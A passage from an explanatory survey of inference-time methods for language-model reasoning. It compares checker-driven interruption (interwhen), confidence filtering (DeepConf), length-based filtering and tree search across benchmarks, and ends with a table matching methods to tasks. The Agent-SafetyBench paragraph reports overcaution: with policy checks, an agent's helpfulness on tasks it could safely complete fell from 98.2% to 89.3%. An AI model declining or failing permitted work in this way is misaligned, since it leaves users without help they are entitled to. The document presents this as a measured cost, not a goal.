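How interruption compares with filtering depends on the model as well as the task. In the earlier version, QwQ-32B scored 85.8% on Maze with plain reasoning and 94.7% with a perfect best-of-4, so its attempts varied much more. With interwhen, it reached only 87.8%.

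The Verina tests come closest to comparing the two methods at equal computation. Both methods checked whether the code compiled and used similar numbers of tokens, but interwhen with restarts solved about 24 more of the 189 programming problems. This is probably because its feedback includes the compiler's error messages and some advice on Lean syntax. A fresh attempt starts without that information and can repeat the same syntax error.

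#### How much the interruption contributes

Some of interwhen's gain on the spatial puzzles may not require an interruption. In the earlier version, Bhat and colleagues also tried a prompt with examples that asked the model to report its steps in a fixed format. The prompt alone raised accuracy on Maze from 88.5% to 95.5%, and adding interwhen raised it to 98.7%. On SpatialMap, the prompt raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.3%, and interwhen raised it to 86.1%. Most of the improvement on both puzzles therefore came from the prompt, though the paper doesn't state how many tokens the prompt used relative to plain reasoning.

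The feedback can also include an explanation of the question. Some maze questions ask whether the exit lies in a certain direction from the start. If the model gets one wrong, it receives feedback that its answer is incorrect and that the question is about general compass direction, not whether the two squares are adjacent. These seem to be yes-or-no questions, so rejecting one answer reveals the other. On SpatialMap, the feedback includes an explanation that an object to the northeast doesn't count as north. A developer could put both explanations in the prompt.

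The checker intervened at least once on 281 of the 1,500 mazes. When the group replayed those traces and asked for an immediate answer, the first piece of feedback raised the average probability of the correct option from 40% to 88%. The feedback clearly affected the model, but the increase reflects clarification and the elimination of options as well as better reasoning.

Reading the model's state from a fork was reliable on mazes, where 5 of about 12,000 states were wrong and 15 were missing. The model's reports of its progress might be wrong far more often in a less structured task.

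### Checking actions before they happen

Filtering is hardest to use when a model takes actions that have real effects. Four attempts at a customer-service task could issue four refunds, and choosing the best attempt afterwards wouldn't cancel the other three. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate copy of the environment for each attempt.

τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench) simulates this kind of work. Its telecom tasks ask an agent to fix a customer's problem while following a company policy, such as adding at most 2 GB of data to an account. interwhen combines three types of check:

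- Policy checks test each proposed action against the written policy. A language model translates the policy into code before the agent starts work.
- Trace checks cover rules that the benchmark enforces but the policy leaves out. The group ran the plain model on ten training tasks, looked for such gaps and added the missing rules.
- Request checks list what the customer asked for and test whether the agent has done it all before it finishes.

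The table gives results for the same Qwen model on 114 tasks, none of which the group used to write the rules. In solo mode, the agent controls all the tools, while in dual mode a simulated customer controls some of them.

| Checks used | Solo success (%) | Solo tokens (%) | Dual success (%) | Dual tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 100 | 24.6 | 100 |
| Policy | 42.1 | 117 | 41.2 | 114 |
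| Policy and trace | 71.1 | 97 | – | – |
| Policy, trace and request | 87.7 | 97 | 55.3 | 105 |
| Request only | 38.7 | 112 | – | – |

The full system gained 55.5 points in solo mode while using about as many tokens as plain reasoning. The policy checks account for 9.9 of those points. The trace checks added 29.0, and they encode rules that the original policy didn't contain. The results by type of check don't include a plain run with the completed policy in its prompt, so it is unclear how much of that 29.0-point gain came from enforcing the rules rather than from telling the model about them. The request checks added the last 16.6 points, far more than they added when used alone.

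These runs compare interwhen with plain reasoning, not with filtering, but they show that checks can be inexpensive. Generating the telecom checkers cost about $2, and the group read all 20 policy rules and found no mistranslations.

On another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, policy and request checks raised the share of safe behaviour from 48.8% to 72.3%. But the agent's helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%, and it used 32% more tokens. These are the drawbacks of disturbing sound work, and whether the gain in safety justifies them depends on how much harm an unsafe action would do.

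Running checks in parallel is risky for actions that the agent can't undo. Rolling back the text doesn't recover money already spent or restore a deleted file, so the program should wait for the check before taking such an action.

### Filtering by confidence

Filtering doesn't need a checker if the model's own probabilities show which attempts to trust. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf that scores each token by

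*C* = −(1/*k*) × Σ log *p*

where the sum covers the *k* most probable options for that token. The score is high when one option dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With *k* = 2 and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

Averaging confidence over a whole attempt can hide a short breakdown, so DeepConf also uses narrower measures, such as the average over the last 2,048 tokens. It keeps the most confident attempts and takes a confidence-weighted vote among their answers. The table shows accuracy in percent with 512 attempts per question. DeepConf here keeps the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students from Harvard and MIT.

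| Model and test | One attempt | Majority vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Majority voting raised the score every time, by 5 to 14 points. Confidence filtering then added a lot for DeepSeek-8B and almost nothing for Qwen3-32B, and it lowered gpt-oss-120B's score on HMMT by 4 points. Keeping so few attempts is risky when the model assigns high confidence to wrong answers. Keeping 90% of attempts was safer, with scores within about 1 point of majority voting on all six rows.

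Majority voting takes far more computation than interwhen. Fu and colleagues calculate that using it to raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% takes 511 extra attempts per question, or about 100 million tokens for the exam. DeepConf can reduce the number of tokens by abandoning attempts early. It completes 16 attempts to set a confidence threshold, then stops any new attempt whose confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below it. It also stops sampling once the weighted votes agree strongly enough. DeepConf used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than running every attempt to the end.

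Later work suggests that confidence filtering is less dependable with fewer attempts. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), filters like DeepConf's barely changed the result of majority voting with 128 attempts, except when they kept only 10%, which left about 13 votes, compared with about 51 in the original experiments. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a study of nine open-weight models, found that selecting the most confident traces can improve or degrade the quality of the reasoning. So developers should test confidence filtering on their own model before relying on it.

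### Discarding long attempts

An even simpler filter discards attempts that run too long. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, compared this filter with a more complex rule on 6,000 attempts at AIME problems by Qwen3-8B. They had the same model, with its reasoning mode off, score each line for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. A series of strong retractions no more than 500 words apart counts as a burst.

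Successful attempts often had isolated corrections early in the trace. Failed attempts had more bursts, especially late in the trace. At a medium threshold on AIME 2024, successful traces contained about 1.9 bursts on average and failed ones about 4.8.

The table compares a filter based on bursts with simple word limits. Accuracy refers to the attempts that each filter kept.

| Filter | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 attempts dropped (%) | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 attempts dropped (%) |
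|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 0 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Over 16,000 words | 76.4 | 13.0 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| Over 12,000 words | 80.6 | 29.9 | 71.7 | 38.7 |
| Over 10,000 words | 82.9 | 38.6 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Over 8,000 words | 71.9 | 49.9 | 54.4 | 61.5 |
| Bursts | 77.8 | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.6 |

The 12,000-word limit beat the burst filter on both exams while dropping fewer attempts, but the burst filter did better than the 8,000-word limit. Scores probably fell under the stricter limits because some questions had no attempts left. The 2,000-word limit scored exactly 10.0% and 6.7%, or three and two questions out of 30, which is consistent with counting every question without a surviving attempt as wrong.

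Bursts are more useful for stopping attempts early. At 2,000 words, a rule based on them dropped 22% of attempts on the 2024 exam and 27% on the 2025 exam with essentially no change in accuracy. By 12,000 words, the simple limit was slightly better again.

A limit that suits one model can be a poor choice for another. On AIME 2024, the median successful attempt was about 1,800 words long for Phi-4-reasoning and 9,400 for Qwen3.5-9B. The best limit also differed between the two exams. Even so, any trigger that fires late in a trace should have to outperform simply dropping the attempt at that point and starting another.

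### Combining the two

A drop in confidence gives a program two options. DeepConf abandons the attempt. The system in *Believe Your Model*, which the section on interrupting words describes, inserts a word such as "wait" and lets the attempt continue. After all the attempts have finished, it also filters them in three steps:

1. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the confidence scores for a question and keeps the attempts that belong to the higher one.
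2. It takes a vote among the low-confidence attempts to find the answer most likely to be wrong. It removes that answer from the high-confidence group, unless it is also that group's leading answer.
3. It divides the remaining attempts into bands by confidence, takes a vote within each band, and then takes a weighted vote among the winners.

Yang and colleagues report results with and without the inserted words, so readers can separate the effect of the words from that of the filter. The results are averages over GPQA-Diamond and four mathematics competitions, with 128 attempts per question.

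| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| Most confident half, weighted vote | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| Full filter, no insertion | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Full filter, with insertion | 77.8 | 76.5 |

Filtering provided about four fifths of the total gain for both models. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the insertions added less than 0.1 points with 8 or 16 attempts and 0.9 points with 128.

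With the insertions, the traces were slightly shorter and running time rose by only 2.3%. The insertions raised single-attempt accuracy but didn't help the models solve new problems. As the number of attempts grew, the share of questions with at least one right answer became about the same with and without them. Inserting a word that carries no information about the problem seems to raise the chance of answers the model could already reach. The argument that interruption can do more than filtering therefore depends on insertions that carry information, such as the compiler errors in interwhen or the corrective steps in *InT*.

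Restarts and informative feedback also work well together. With Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, interwhen raised accuracy on ZebraLogic X-Large from 23.4% to 29.2%, while best-of-4 reached 43.8% with about four times as many tokens as plain reasoning. Allowing interwhen up to four attempts raised accuracy to 50.5% with only three times as many.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, tested a broader combination. Their controller builds a tree of partial solutions. At each point, it can extend a branch, drop it, repair it, give an answer or abstain. A language model scores the branches without access to the correct answers. The group gave every multi-attempt method the same maximum budget of 16, which included calls for scoring and repair. With Claude 4.5 as the underlying model, accuracy was as follows:

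| Method | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 78.5 | 74.2 | 42.5 | 67.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 84.2 | 79.6 | 47.8 | 71.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 87.4 | 83.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| ReST-MCTS, another tree search | 89.2 | 85.2 | 53.2 | 76.3 |
| CoT²-Meta | 92.8 | 90.4 | 56.7 | 79.3 |

At a matched budget, judging partial solutions worked better than sampling 16 complete ones. This only partly supports interruption, because dropping a weak branch is a form of filtering that happens before the answer is finished. Ma and colleagues found that removing the tree, which gives the system several lines of reasoning to choose from, hurt performance more than removing any other component. The controller also works with separate, prompted steps rather than editing one long reasoning trace, so its results may not carry over to a model that is stuck after writing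 20,000 tokens.

### Which approach suits which task

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can check. Some rows in the table follow directly from the experiments, but the rows for a single attempt without a checker and for actions without a checker are inferences from weaker evidence.

| What the developer can check | Parallel runs affordable | Can actions be undone? | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|
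| The final answer, exactly | One at a time | Yes, or there are none | Make fresh attempts until one passes. Add checks during the reasoning if they can end it early |
| The final answer, exactly | Several | Yes, or there are none | Use best-of-N if speed matters more than cost |
| The final answer, but the model almost never gets it right | Any number | Yes, or there are none | Interrupt with specific feedback or a hint, since more attempts will mostly fail too |
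| Intermediate steps, but not the final answer | One or a few | Yes, or there are none | Interrupt when a step breaks a rule, and restart after repeated failures |
| Nothing reliable | 100 or more | Yes, or there are none | Vote, with confidence filtering if it has worked for this model on other questions |
| Nothing reliable | About 5 to 50 | Yes, or there are none | Take a majority vote, perhaps after dropping unusually long attempts |
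| Nothing reliable | One | Yes, or there are none | Leave the trace alone unless a pilot shows that interrupting rescues more answers than it spoils |
| Each action, against written rules | Any number | No | Check each action before it happens, and make the agent wait for the result |
| Nothing reliable | Any number | No | Run attempts in a simulation if there is one, and have a person approve the real actions |

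If two rows apply, the checks can be combined. A coding agent might compile its code while it reasons, run the full tests on each finished version, and start again if the tests fail. It should still wait for approval before changing a live database, even if all the tests pass.
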